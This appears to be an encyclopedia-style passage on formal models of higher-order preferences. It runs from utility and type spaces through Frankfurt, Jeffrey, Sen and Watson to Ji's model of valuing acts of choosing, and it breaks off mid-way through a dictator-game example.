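# Formal models of preferences over outcomes that include preferences

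## Preferences about preferences, and why defining them is difficult

In economics and decision theory, a preference is a comparison in which an agent likes one thing better than another. She usually compares meals, jobs, bundles of goods or whole courses of events. But sometimes the things she compares contain preferences, her own or somebody else's, and this causes problems for the usual way of modelling her.

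People can have preferences about the preferences they have now, those they might have later, and those of other people. A smoker wants a cigarette and wishes she did not want one. A music student finds Bartók's string quartets ugly but takes a course on them, hoping to come to like them. A parent would be pleased if her son practised the piano and more pleased if he wanted to, and she has doubts about making him practise against his will.

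The standard model starts with a list of outcomes, which are the things a preference ranks, and then adds an agent who ranks them. If some of the outcomes contain rankings, this procedure is circular, because completing the list requires knowing the rankings, which can't be written down without the list.

Some economists would reply that the smoker and the student can be modeled without new formal tools. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that stable preferences, combined with changes in prices and income, can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of marketing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) reports their argument along with reasons to doubt that it explains so much. One reason is that it is hard to make sense of refining one's taste or restraining one's appetites without real changes of preference. The argument also doesn't address the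 case of the parent, who cares about her child's preferences however stable they are.

### Orders, utilities and lotteries

A *preference order* is a relation that records which of two outcomes an agent ranks higher. The notation A ≻ B means that the agent ranks A strictly above B. An order is *complete* if every pair of outcomes is either ranked or tied, and *incomplete* if some pair is neither. For example, an agent with coffee ≻ tea ≻ water has a complete order over the three drinks, while an agent who ranks coffee and tea above water but cannot compare coffee with tea has an incomplete one.

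Economists usually assume that preferences are complete, which is a strong assumption. One of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples is a person who cannot say whether she prefers the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. More reflection may not help her. She is not simply indifferent, either. Someone who is indifferent between coffee and tea would prefer a slightly better coffee to the tea, but someone who cannot compare the two might not.

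The usual formal model of an incomplete preference is a *strict partial order*. This is a transitive relation (if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, then A ≻ C) in which nothing is better than itself and some pairs may be unranked. It can handle an old puzzle about 1,000 cups of coffee, with no sugar in the first, one grain in the second, and so on up to 999 grains in the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups. If an agent treats neighbours as tied, and ties are transitive, she has to conclude that the first cup ties with the last, even though she finds the last one disgusting. With a strict partial order, she can rank the first cup above the last and leave neighbours unranked without violating either condition.

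A *utility function* u gives each outcome a number, so that A ≻ B exactly when u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so 3, 2, 1 and 100, 5, 0 both represent coffee ≻ tea ≻ water. Every complete and transitive order on a finite set has a utility function, but some on infinite sets do not. Gérard Debreu's 1954 counterexample uses a *lexicographic* order, which ranks pairs of numbers by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. If an order is incomplete, a single function can still satisfy u(A) > u(B) whenever A ≻ B, but u(A) > u(B) does not imply A ≻ B, because the order may not rank A and B at all. Some models therefore use a set of functions, called a *multi-utility*.

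A *lottery* is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, such as coffee with probability 0.7 and water with probability 0.3. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 that if an agent's ranking of lotteries meets certain consistency conditions, she ranks them by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of some utility function on the outcomes. That function is her *von Neumann–Morgenstern utility*. To find it for the three drinks, we set coffee at 1 and water at 0. If she is indifferent between tea for certain and the lottery above, then tea has utility 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The sizes of the gaps between utilities are now meaningful, so going from water to tea is a bigger improvement for her than going from tea to coffee. We can still shift or stretch the whole scale, as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but utilities of 100 for coffee, 5 for tea and 0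 for water would now describe an agent with different preferences.

### Types and the spaces they live in

A *type* is a label for a complete description of an agent's preferences, including her preferences about types, and the set of types in a model is its *type space*. The economist Marcus Pivato has a pleasant example with two drinkers. Scott prefers scotch to bourbon and Bob prefers bourbon to scotch. As Pivato (2024), in the conference slides *Universal recursive preference structures*, points out, one can ask which drink is better, but also which combination of drinker and drink it is better to be. A possible answer, from best to worst:

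1. Scott with a Lagavulin (a scotch)
2. Bob with a Buffalo Trace (a bourbon)
3. Bob with a Lagavulin
4. Scott with a Buffalo Trace

A person with this ranking would rather like bourbon and get bourbon than like scotch and get bourbon. Two separate rankings, one of drinks and one of tastes, could not represent this preference, because which taste is better to have depends on which drink the person gets. The ranking therefore has to be over pairs, each consisting of a type and an outcome.

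The remaining terms come from topology, the mathematics of nearness. Some of these models require infinite type spaces, and on an infinite space we need a way to say that two preferences are nearly the same.

A strict order is *continuous* if, whenever A is preferred to B (A ≻ B), every outcome close enough to A is also preferred to every outcome close enough to B. Equivalently, the set of pairs with A ≻ B is open (Pivato, *Universal recursive preference structures*, working paper, 2024). An agent who wants as little sugar as possible has a continuous order over amounts of sugar. An agent who wants exactly one gram, and finds all other amounts equally bad, does not, because they prefer one gram to two grams but don't prefer 1.001 grams to two grams.

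A space is *compact*, roughly, if no sequence of its points can approach a limit that is missing from the space. The numbers from 0 to 1, endpoints included, form a compact space. Without 0, the space is no longer compact, because the sequence 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … approaches 0, which is now missing.

The *hyperspace* of a space X is the space whose points are the nonempty closed subsets of X. (A subset is closed if it contains all its limits.) For example, the hyperspace of the two-point space {a, b} has three points, {a}, {b} and {a, b}. Hyperspaces are relevant to preferences because one can store an order as a set of pairs, which makes a collection of orders a collection of sets.

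*Hausdorff distance* then measures how far apart two closed sets are. For each point of A, find the distance to the nearest point of B, and keep the largest of these distances. Do the same from B to A. The Hausdorff distance is the larger of the two results. With A = {0, 4} and B = {1, 2, 7}:

- From A to B: 0 is 1 away from its nearest point, and 4 is 2 away, so the largest distance is 2.
- From B to A: 1 is 1 away, 2 is 2 away, and 7 is 3 away, so the largest distance is 3.

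The Hausdorff distance is therefore 3. Measuring only from A to B would be a mistake because it would miss the stray 7 in B.

### The regress

The smoker's wish not to want cigarettes is a *second-order preference*, a preference whose outcomes are or include ordinary first-order preferences. Third-order preferences are about second-order ones, and so on, and a *metapreference* is any preference of the second order or higher. Philosophers, most famously Harry Frankfurt, became interested in these preferences partly because they give people grounds for criticising their own desires. If a lazy man would prefer not to prefer idleness, his preference for idleness fails his own standard, even if reason cannot find fault with a basic desire as such, as followers of David Hume hold.

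Pivato presents the difficulty as a problem about freedom. A person with no choice over her preferences is arguably not autonomous, because she pursues goals she did not choose. Suppose instead that she has a second-order preference, ≻₂, over all possible first-order preferences over outcomes. She selects the best first-order preference, ≻₁, according to ≻₂, and then selects the best outcome according to ≻₁. If she also chose ≻₂, she must have used a third-order preference, ≻₃, and the same question arises for ≻₃. If she did not choose ≻₂, she is arguably still not autonomous, because her choice of ≻₁ depends on a preference she did not choose.

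Given the smoker's case, I don't think we can dismiss this problem just by saying that nobody really has third-order preferences.

She may come to believe that a health campaign planted her wish to be rid of the craving, and wish that she could smoke in peace. This third-order preference favors smoking.

The number of possible preferences also grows quickly with each order. If the smoker has two outcomes, smoking and not smoking, she has three possible complete first-order preferences, counting indifference. Three things can be ranked in 13 ways with ties allowed, so she has 13 possible second-order preferences. Ranking those 13 gives 526,858,348,381 possible third-order preferences.

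Preferences about preferences raise two worries. The first is that an agent can never start choosing if every choice has to wait for a choice at the level above. The second is that a full description of her preferences has no last level. An endless description need not be a defect (the decimal expansion of π has no last digit either), provided that the levels fit together, and mathematicians have good tools for building such objects. It is much less clear whether those tools help the agent who is waiting to choose.

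Philosophers have not agreed on how to answer the regress objection. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) divides the replies into a "structural" camp, with Frankfurt and Michael Bratman, and a "procedural" camp, with Dworkin, Christman and Mele, and finds difficulties in both. In 1998, Elijah Millgram went further and questioned even the first move from preferences to preferences about preferences. In his example, as retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a car salesman makes himself like useless accessories so that he can sell them better. He loses his job, and the dealer offers him a car with all the accessories. Because he remembers how he acquired the taste, he does not act on it, and Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine preference.

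That objection is serious for a theory of how people acquire preferences, but less so for the formal models. Pivato, for example, asks how an ideally rational agent could choose her preferences and leaves aside how people actually do it. People can also rank things they have no power to choose, such as tomorrow's weather or a child's ambitions.

### Too many preferences for any set of types

An obvious way to stop the regress is to have each type rank all the types, including itself, so that no higher level is needed. In the smoker's case, the types are Craver, her present type, and Abstainer, the type she would like to be. Both rank Abstainer above Craver. The definition isn't circular, because the types are only labels, which can be written down before a ranking is attached to each.

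Trouble starts with a more ambitious demand, namely that the type space contain a type for *every* preference an agent could have about types. An agent who is to choose her preferences freely would seem to need just that. Craver and Abstainer already fall short. Two labels allow three strict partial orders (Craver on top, Abstainer on top, neither on top), and there are only two labels to carry them. A third type does not help, because it brings new rankings with it. With types a, b and c and a single outcome, the possible orders are these:

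| Shape of the order | Example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing ranked | a, b and c all unranked | 1 |
| One pair ranked | a ≻ b, with c unranked | 6 |
| One type above the other two | a ≻ b and a ≻ c | 3 |
| Two types above the third | a ≻ c and b ≻ c | 3 |
| A full chain | a ≻ b ≻ c | 6 |
| Total | | 19 |

So with three types there are 19 strict partial orders. Requiring completeness removes only the six with a single ranked pair, because c would have to tie with both a and b even though a is ranked above b. That leaves 13 orders. With four types there are 219 strict partial orders.

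Possible preferences over types outnumber the types even when there are infinitely many types, because, as Georg Cantor proved, every set has more subsets than members. For any set S of types, there is a possible agent that ranks every type in S above every type outside S and makes no other distinctions. Different sets yield different rankings, except that the empty set and the set of all types both yield the ranking that makes no distinctions. So there are at least as many possible preferences as there are sets of types, minus one.

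There are always more sets of types than types. Suppose we could pair every type with a set of types, leaving no set out. Let D be the set of all types that do not belong to the set they are paired with. D is a set of types, so some type d must be paired with it. If d belongs to D, then d belongs to the set it is paired with, so the definition of D excludes it. If d does not belong to D, the definition includes it. Both cases are contradictory, so no such pairing exists.

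The one lost ranking makes no difference. For n types there are at least 2ⁿ − 1 rankings, which is more than n as soon as n is 2 or more, and removing one member from an infinite collection does not make it any smaller. Pivato states the result for pairs of a type and an outcome: the possible preferences over such pairs always outnumber the types. (There is a trivial exception, with one type and one outcome, where there is nothing to rank.)

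Cantor's argument does not rule out self-reference, as Craver and Abstainer show. It also works only if every set of types, however scattered, can be someone's top rank. A model that allows fewer preferences might still have a type for each of them.

### Finite, hierarchical and self-referring models

The simplest response is to stop at a finite order. The modeller might treat second-order preferences as the last ones and take them as given, just as ordinary economics takes first-order preferences as given. Ji's *Preference over preferences* is a model of this kind, and its treatment of paternalism and libertarianism is close to the example of the parent with the piano. Size causes no difficulty, because second-order preferences rank first-order ones and no set has to contain the rankings of its own members. This approach sets the regress question aside without answering it, which is reasonable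 for many purposes.

A hierarchical model instead specifies each order of preferences in turn, then takes a limit, an object that contains every order at once. Arvanitis, Argyropoulos and Vassilakis (2025), in a working paper, describe "universal preference spaces" as limits of infinite regresses. Pivato also mentions a hierarchical model, which would handle the interplay of tastes and drinks in the Scott and Bob example, but he calls it much more complicated than the approach he prefers.

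Pivato's preferred approach is to let types refer to themselves and to admit only well-behaved preferences. In his *recursive preference structures*, each type carries a continuous strict partial order over pairs of a type and an outcome. ("Recursive utility" in economics usually means something else, namely utility today computed from today's consumption and the utility of tomorrow, as in *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026).)

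Requiring preferences to be continuous removes an enormous number of orders, including that of an agent who insists on exactly one gram of sugar. A continuous order corresponds to a closed set of pairs, and although there are far more sets of numbers between 0 and 1 than numbers, there are only as many *closed* sets as numbers. On a finite type space with finitely many outcomes, however, every point is isolated, so every order is continuous and the restriction removes nothing. With three types, for example, there are still at least 19 orders. Apart from the trivial case, then, a self-referring model with room for every continuous preference must have infinitely many types, even if the agent is only deciding whether to smoke.

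## Ranking one's own preferences in Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

In the 1970s the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, the decision theorist Richard Jeffrey and the economist Amartya Sen each described people who rank their own preferences, and none needed an infinite space to do so. Frankfurt wanted an account of free will. Jeffrey wanted a logic in which statements about preferences could contain other such statements. Sen wanted economists to stop using a single ranking to represent a person's interests, morals and choices.

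### Wanting a desire to win

Frankfurt's essay "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" appeared in 1971, and Watson (1982) reprinted it with his own reply in *Free Will*. Frankfurt calls a desire to do or not to do something a first-order desire. People have many of these at once, and he reserves the word "will" for the one that moves them to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire.

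One of Frankfurt's examples is a physician who treats drug addicts and believes he would help them more if he knew how it feels to crave the drug. So he wants to want it, but he has no wish to take it, and may even put it out of his own reach before the craving starts. Another man wants not just to have a desire to concentrate on his work, but for that desire to be the one that moves him to act. Frankfurt calls this wish a *second-order volition*. The man can hardly have it unless he already has the desire to work, whereas the physician can want to want the drug without wanting it at all.

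Second-order volitions make someone a person in Frankfurt's sense. He calls a creature without them a *wanton*, and counts animals and very young children as wantons. A wanton may reason very well about how to get what it wants, but it doesn't care which of its desires it acts on.

Frankfurt describes three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug, also wants to refrain, and wants to be moved by the desire to refrain. The craving always moves him instead, so his will is not free. The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he does not care which one moves him. The willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore it if it faded. His will is not free either, since the craving would move him even if he wanted to be moved by a different desire. But Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely, because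 he wants to be moved by the craving, and that he may therefore be morally responsible for taking it.

All three addicts take the drug, so an observer who recorded only what they took could not tell them apart. Whether their preferences differ depends on how preference is defined. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving mental states out of economics, though most economists did not follow him that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. On Samuelson's definition the unwilling addict prefers the drug, although his second-order volition could still show in other choices, such as signing himself into a clinic. If a preference is a mental ranking instead, we have to decide whether it records the strength of his desires or his view of which one he should act on.

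### A ranking that includes statements about itself

Jeffrey's "Preference among Preferences" came out in 1974, and he reprinted it with revisions in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Jeffrey, like most philosophers, takes preferences to rank propositions, which can be true or false, whereas economists usually take them to rank bundles of goods. To prefer smoking to abstaining is to prefer the truth of "I smoke" to the truth of "I abstain". "I prefer smoking to abstaining" is also a proposition, so a person can rank it too.

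Jeffrey represents preference with a connective, "Pref", which joins two sentences into a longer one. Moutafakis (1987) explains in *Richard C. Jeffrey's Logic of First and Higher-Order Preferences* that this sign belongs to the same grammatical category as C. I. Lewis's symbol for strict implication. Because "A Pref B" is itself a sentence, it can stand on either side of another "Pref", so a single ranking can cover preferences of several orders.

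Jeffrey's smoker prefers smoking, but would prefer to have the opposite preference. We can write the case with four propositions:

- S: she smokes.
- N: she abstains.
- P: she prefers S to N.
- Q: she prefers N to S.

Her two preferences, S ≻ N and Q ≻ P, don't contradict each other because they rank different pairs. She would contradict herself if she ranked the same pair both ways, for example S ≻ N together with N ≻ S. Q is the statement that N ≻ S, but she can rank a statement highly without its being true, just as she can prefer sunshine on a rainy day. Her preferences don't violate transitivity either, because nothing yet connects the pair S and N with the pair P and Q. All four fit in one consistent order, such as Q ≻ S ≻ P ≻ N.

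It is less obvious what it means to rank S above P, since she can smoke *and* prefer smoking. Most preference logic assumes that the alternatives exclude one another. Jeffrey's decision theory, which he had published in 1965, deals with overlapping propositions by giving each one a *desirability*. This is the average value of the different ways in which the proposition could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the smoker considers three cases possible, with these made-up numbers:

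| Case | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|
| She prefers smoking and smokes | 0.6 | 6 |
| She prefers smoking but abstains | 0.3 | 0 |
| She prefers abstaining and abstains | 0.1 | 10 |

S is true only in the first case, so its desirability is 6. N is true in the other two, so its desirability is (0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 10) / 0.4 = 2.5. P is true in the first two, so its desirability is (0.6 × 6 + 0.3 × 0) / 0.9 = 4. Q has desirability 10. The order is therefore Q ≻ S ≻ P ≻ N, and the smoker's two preferences are consistent in this stronger sense as well.

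Her rankings stop being consistent if her preferences always determine what she does. If the second case's probability of 0.3 is moved to the first, S and P are true in exactly the same case, with desirability 6, and N and Q are true only in the last case, with desirability 10. If she ranks Q above P, she must then rank N above S, so she no longer prefers smoking. With these values, her rankings are consistent only if she expects to abstain more than about 7 per cent of the time when she prefers smoking.

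She might reply that she should hold her present preference fixed and compare only the first two cases, 6 against 0. Smoking is then better, however rarely she resists. Causal decision theories, developed from the late 1970s, would support her, because smoking today does not cause the preference she already has. Jeffrey's formula, by contrast, treats her smoking partly as evidence about what kind of person she is. Whether her preferences are consistent therefore depends on more than their logical form.

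Jeffrey's framework also leaves open how well the smoker knows her own preferences. She assigns a probability of 0.9 to preferring to smoke, although the calculation shows that she does prefer it. If she were certain of this, Q would have probability 0, and calculating its desirability would require dividing by zero. Perhaps Q should describe a preference she could have tomorrow, but then P and Q would have to include dates.

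The logic also leaves open what must be true of her for P to hold. Frankfurt's physician wants to feel a craving, whereas Ji (2025), in *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, understands preferring a preference as preferring to behave as if one held it. Cantor's counting argument applies here too, so the list cannot include a statement for every possible ranking of its own statements. Finally, Q ≻ P and S ≻ N alone do not determine whether she should light the cigarette.

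### Rankings of whole orderings

Sen keeps outcomes and preferences separate. If X is a set of outcomes and Y is the set of possible orderings of X, a *metaranking* is a ranking of the members of Y. In "Choice, Orderings and Morality" (1974), Sen applied metarankings to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two prisoners, here called Anna and Ben, must each decide, without consulting the other, whether to confess. In the table below, the first number in each cell is Anna's payoff and the second is Ben's, with 3 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst.

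| | Ben stays silent | Ben confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays silent** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Anna confesses** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ben stays silent, Anna gets 3 by confessing and 2 by staying silent. If he confesses, she gets 1 by confessing and 0 by staying silent. She does better by confessing either way, and so does Ben. They both confess and get 1 each, though they would have got 2 each if both had stayed silent.

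Sen compares the ordering behind these payoffs with two others. Here are Anna's versions of all three (Ben's are the same with the names exchanged):

| Anna's ordering | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Only Anna confesses | Neither confesses | Both confess | Only Ben confesses |
| Assurance | Neither confesses | Only Anna confesses | Both confess | Only Ben confesses |
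| Other-regarding | Neither confesses | Only Ben confesses | Only Anna confesses | Both confess |

Sen had introduced the assurance game in a 1967 paper about saving. The assurance ordering swaps only the top two outcomes of the first ordering. Anna now prefers to stay silent if Ben does, but she still prefers to confess if he confesses. With the other-regarding ordering, she prefers to stay silent whatever Ben does.

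If both prisoners know each other's orderings, the results are as follows:

| | Ben: dilemma | Ben: assurance | Ben: other-regarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Anna: dilemma** | Both confess | Both confess | Only Anna confesses |
| **Anna: assurance** | Both confess | Both stay silent, or both confess | Both stay silent |
| **Anna: other-regarding** | Only Ben confesses | Both stay silent | Both stay silent |

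The middle cell has two possible results because each prisoner wants to do whatever the other does. Suppose Anna thinks Ben will stay silent with probability p, and assign the utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the outcomes in her assurance ordering, from best to worst. Her expected utility is 3p if she stays silent and 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, if she confesses, so she stays silent if p is greater than one half. The name "assurance" fits because good preferences aren't enough to keep both prisoners silent if they don't trust each other.

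A natural moral metaranking places the other-regarding ordering first, the assurance ordering second and the dilemma ordering last. Suppose Anna and Ben both have the dilemma ordering but *act as if* they had the other-regarding one. Both stay silent, and each gets 2 instead of 1, measured by the selfish preferences they still have. A metaranking can therefore improve the result without changing anyone's tastes, if it affects what people do.

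Anna risks getting 0 if she acts on the other-regarding ordering, because Ben may keep to the dilemma ordering. The assurance ordering is safer, since she never gets less than 1 if she knows what Ben will do. It can also be more stable. If both prisoners are other-regarding, Anna can get 3 instead of 2 by going back to the dilemma ordering. But if both have the assurance ordering and trust each other, going back lowers her payoff from 2 to 1, as long as Ben notices and confesses too. This is a good reason to rank all three orderings instead of only naming the most moral one, because a society that can't get people to adopt the top ordering may still get them to adopt the second.

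Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, used metarankings more widely. He distinguished the ranking that reflects a person's welfare, the ranking that reflects her interests without any sympathy for others, and the ranking on which she acts. The "rational fool" of the title is someone who has one all-purpose ranking instead of these three. A metaranking can be moral, but it can also express a wish for different tastes, such as wishing that one enjoyed vegetarian food more.

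A metaranking compares orderings separately from outcomes, so it cannot express a preference like the one in the Scott and Bob example. Anna might think it best to be other-regarding when she and Ben both stay silent, but better to be selfish when he takes advantage of her.

### Why should a higher-order preference count for more?

A smoker may want a cigarette and also want not to want it. In his 1975 essay "Free Agency", Gary Watson questioned whether the second desire represents what she *really* wants. He argued that second-order volitions are themselves desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of competing desires. The smoker might be a wanton about her second-order desires, not caring which of them wins. A third-order desire would not help, because she might not care about that one either.

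Frankfurt anticipated the regress, writing in 1971 that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep a person from demanding a desire of the next order every time. He answered that someone can identify *decisively* with a first-order desire, and that this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. If we ask the man who wants to concentrate whether he wants to want to concentrate, he can properly reply that the question does not arise.

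Watson found this unhelpful. If "decisive" just means that the man refuses to go up another level, the stopping place is arbitrary. If the commitment itself has authority, the hierarchy is unnecessary, because he could commit himself directly to working, which is a first-order matter. Frankfurt's own essay makes it harder to rely on the hierarchy alone, since he allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously and without serious thought.

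Watson distinguished desires from values. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet but see no value in doing so. A person's values are, roughly, the ends and principles that she would defend in a cool moment as part of a good life. They have authority because she can reject some of them only from the standpoint of others, and if she rejected them all she would have no standpoint left. On this account, the smoker's second-order volition is a by-product of her judgement that abstaining is better, which gives her a reason both to abstain and to want to act on her desire to abstain.

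That seems right about many ordinary decisions, in which people think about what to do and not about their desires. It fits the music student less well, because she wants to like Bartók, and no course of action would satisfy her if it left her taste unchanged. Watson's theory also has a problem with the origins of values. In his introduction to the 1982 collection, he asks whether the citizens of *Brave New World* might have effective second-order volitions, and admits in a footnote that the difficulty applies equally to his own theory. In 1987 he also conceded that people sometimes commit themselves fully to a course of action without judging it best.

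Frankfurt returned to the regress objection in later papers. In "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), he compared the decisive person to someone who checks a sum. She can stop checking without being arbitrary if she is confident that another check would give the same answer. This explains why someone might reasonably stop, but a sum has a correct answer whatever she thinks of it, and it is not clear what would make an answer correct when she asks which desire to be moved by. In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), he said that identification requires only that she be *satisfied* with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no interest in changing it. This avoids the regress, because a lack of interest is not another desire. But a depressed or resigned person may also have no interest in changing her desires.

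Michael Bratman gives the authority to policies instead. The smoker might adopt a policy of not treating her craving as a reason. Such a policy has a better claim to authority than a passing desire does, because it coordinates her decisions over months and years, which helps make them the decisions of one continuing agent. Gerald Dworkin and John Christman look at where her attitudes came from. Christman, roughly, asks whether she would have resisted the process that produced them if she had attended to it. This is useful if she suspects that a health campaign planted her wish to quit, since neither having a policy nor feeling satisfied could rule that out. *Disputing Autonomy* argues that both approaches treat autonomy as a metaphysical matter, and so have trouble with how people claim it in practice and dispute each other's claims.

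Decision theorists need to know how a second-order preference should affect a person's choices. Alfred Mele raised the possibility in 1992 of a decision theory in which higher-order preferences override lower-order ones. As a general rule, this would be lexicographic, so even the weakest second-order preference would outweigh the strongest first-order one. A woman who slightly prefers to be someone who prefers opera to pop would always have to choose opera, however much she disliked it. A. C. W. Bethel had described a case in 1980 in which a man sides with his first-order preference instead. The man wants a Porsche and wishes he didn't want such things, but he concludes that he should get rid of the wish because it is spoiling his fun.

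A more modest rule puts preferences of both orders into one ranking, as Jeffrey's framework allows, and counts the second-order ones when an action would change or maintain a first-order preference. The smoker then has a reason to join a programme that would weaken her craving and to refuse a cigarette that would strengthen it. If one more cigarette would not affect the craving, her wish to be rid of it gives her no reason to refuse.

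## Valuing the act of choosing in Ji's model

A smoker may want to refuse a cigarette even if smoking it would not change her craving, because she would be proud of refusing and ashamed of accepting. The economist Jun Hyun Ji models such attitudes in a working paper he has revised several times since 2024. In his model, an agent ranks acts of choosing, and preferring one preference to another means preferring to act on it.

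An act of choosing is a pair (x, A), where A is a menu and x is the option someone takes from it. The pair (coffee, {coffee, beer}) stands for "preferring coffee to beer". If the menu has only one option, as in (coffee, {coffee}), the choice is *vacuous*, since the person gives nothing up.

Ji separates the *chooser*, who picks from the menus, from a *judge*, who ranks his choices. They can be the same person, as with the smoker, or two people, such as a child and a parent. In the basic version of the model, the judge cares only about how the chooser chooses, not what he ends up with.

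Tying preferences to choices makes them easier to observe, but it leaves some preferences out of the model. In one of Ji's examples, a man has decided not to kill but still wishes he had no desire to, and the model does not cover that wish. The model also does not distinguish a scotch lover from a bourbon lover when each has only bourbon available, although in the Scott and Bob example the scotch lover's case was the worst and the bourbon lover's was the second-best.

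### The axioms

The options include lotteries, so a menu with coffee and beer also contains every coin toss between them. Ji includes these because nobody can stop the chooser from tossing a coin in his head. He also proves a similar theorem for menus without the coin tosses.

Two of the eight axioms restrict what the judge considers. She ignores how the chooser ranks the options he rejected, and she neither likes nor dislikes indifference as such. Three more are the usual conditions of expected utility theory, applied to acts of choosing: her ranking is complete and transitive, it is continuous, and mixing two acts with the same third act does not reverse their order. Another two give her an *ideal* ranking of the options, which also obeys expected utility theory and applies to every menu. If she would rather he chose coffee than beer from one menu, she has the same preference for any menu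 that has both.

None of this determines how she compares choices from different menus. The last axiom, *Relativity*, requires that for any two menus, some choice from one is exactly as good as some choice from the other, so even a bad menu allows a good choice. Ji imagines an investor looking for a partner who cares about money. One candidate took $10 when the alternative was nothing, and another took $20 when he could have had $30. The investor prefers the first candidate, who ended up with less.

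Relativity rules out valuing outcomes for themselves. Suppose it fails for menus A and B, so that no choice from A is exactly as good as any choice from B. Since each menu contains all the mixtures of its options, the values of the choices from each menu form an unbroken range. The two ranges don't overlap, so one lies entirely above the other, and every choice from A, say, is better than every choice from B. Menu A then gives the better result whatever the chooser prefers, and Ji concludes that the judge must care about the outcomes on the menus. For one-option menus, Relativity makes (coffee, {coffee}) and (beer, {beer}) equally good, so a judge who was simply glad that the chooser got coffee would violate it.

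Ji's conclusion is a little too strong, because a judge can dislike a menu for other reasons. A manager might find it degrading to pick which of two colleagues to dismiss, even by tossing a coin, and might wish the decision were not hers. She objects to the act of choosing, whoever loses the job, and Relativity also rules out this attitude.

### Measuring a choice against a reference

By Relativity, every menu A has some option r(A) whose choosing is exactly as good as a vacuous choice. Ji calls it the *reference* of the menu. His theorem is that the axioms hold exactly when the judge ranks acts of choosing by

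V(x, A) = v(x) − v(r(A)),

where v is a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function for her ideal ranking, and the reference of a mixture of two menus has the correspondingly averaged value. We can shift or stretch v as usual, but once we fix its scale, her ranking determines the value of every reference.

The main step in the proof is to compare choices from different menus by putting them into a single menu. Suppose a fair coin decides whether the chooser faces A or B, and he has two possible plans:

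- Choose x if he faces A, and r(B) if he faces B.
- Choose r(A) if he faces A, and y if he faces B.

Choosing r(A) from A is as good as choosing r(B) from B, so the plan with x is better exactly when choosing x from A is better than choosing y from B. Both plans are also choices from the same combined menu, so the judge's ideal ranking applies, and the plan with x is better if ½v(x) + ½v(r(B)) > ½v(r(A)) + ½v(y). Rearranging gives v(x) − v(r(A)) > v(y) − v(r(B)), which is the comparison in the theorem.

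At least two menus are necessary. On a single menu, v(r(A)) is constant, so the judge ranks choices just as she ranks options. Ji thinks this explains why second-order preferences can look redundant in examples such as Jeffrey's, where the smoker chooses only between smoking and abstaining.

Suppose an alcoholic believes that he should prefer coffee to beer, with v(coffee) = 1 and v(beer) = 0. Ji describes two extreme attitudes that he could take to his own choices. Under *pure paternalism*, an act of choosing is never better than a vacuous choice, and the reference is the best option on the menu. Under *pure libertarianism*, an act of choosing is never worse than a vacuous choice, and the reference is the worst option.

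| Act of choosing | Pure paternalism | Pure libertarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee from {coffee, beer} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Beer from {coffee, beer} | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Coffee from {coffee} | 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Beer from {beer} | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Ji interprets positive values as pride and negative values as guilt or disappointment. The paternalist can feel guilty but never proud, so if there is any chance that he will pick the beer, he would rather have no choice, even if that means having only beer. The libertarian can feel proud but never guilty, so he would rather have both drinks available, even if he will probably choose beer.

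An attitude between these two can depend more on the details of the menu. In another of Ji's examples, a parent values homework at 10, playing outside at 2 and television at 0. Her son can do homework or watch television, and he chooses homework 55 per cent of the time, so the average value of his choices is 5.5. Her daughter plays outside, sometimes with television as an alternative and sometimes with no alternative.

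| Value of the reference | Son | Daughter, with television available | Daughter, with no alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best option | −4.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst option | 5.5 | 2 | 0 |
| Halfway between them | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A purely paternalistic parent always rewards the daughter, and a purely libertarian one always rewards the son. A parent halfway between these two types rewards the daughter if she gave up television and otherwise rewards the son.

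### Why the best option can spoil the best choice

People feel little pride in choosing safe water over polluted water, even though safe water is much better. A libertarian judge would give that choice a high value. Ji's main result deals with this by adding a second utility function, u, for the preference that the judge *expects* the chooser to have. The value of the reference is now

v(r(A)) = (highest v + u on the menu) − (highest u on the menu).

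Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer introduced a formula of this form in 2001 to model temptation. Ji gets it by adding an axiom that places the reference of two combined menus between the references of the separate menus. If the expected and ideal preferences agree (u = v), the reference is the best option, so the judge is a pure paternalist and takes no pride in the safe water. If they are exactly opposed (u = −v), the reference is the worst option, and she is a pure libertarian.

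Ji applies it to the *dictator game*, in which a dictator divides money between himself and a passive recipient. Suppose the dictator can choose a fair allocation, with 5 for each player, or a selfish one, with 6 for himself and 4 for the recipient. The dictator expects to be selfish, so u is his own share, but he thinks that ideally he should be generous, so v is the recipient's share.

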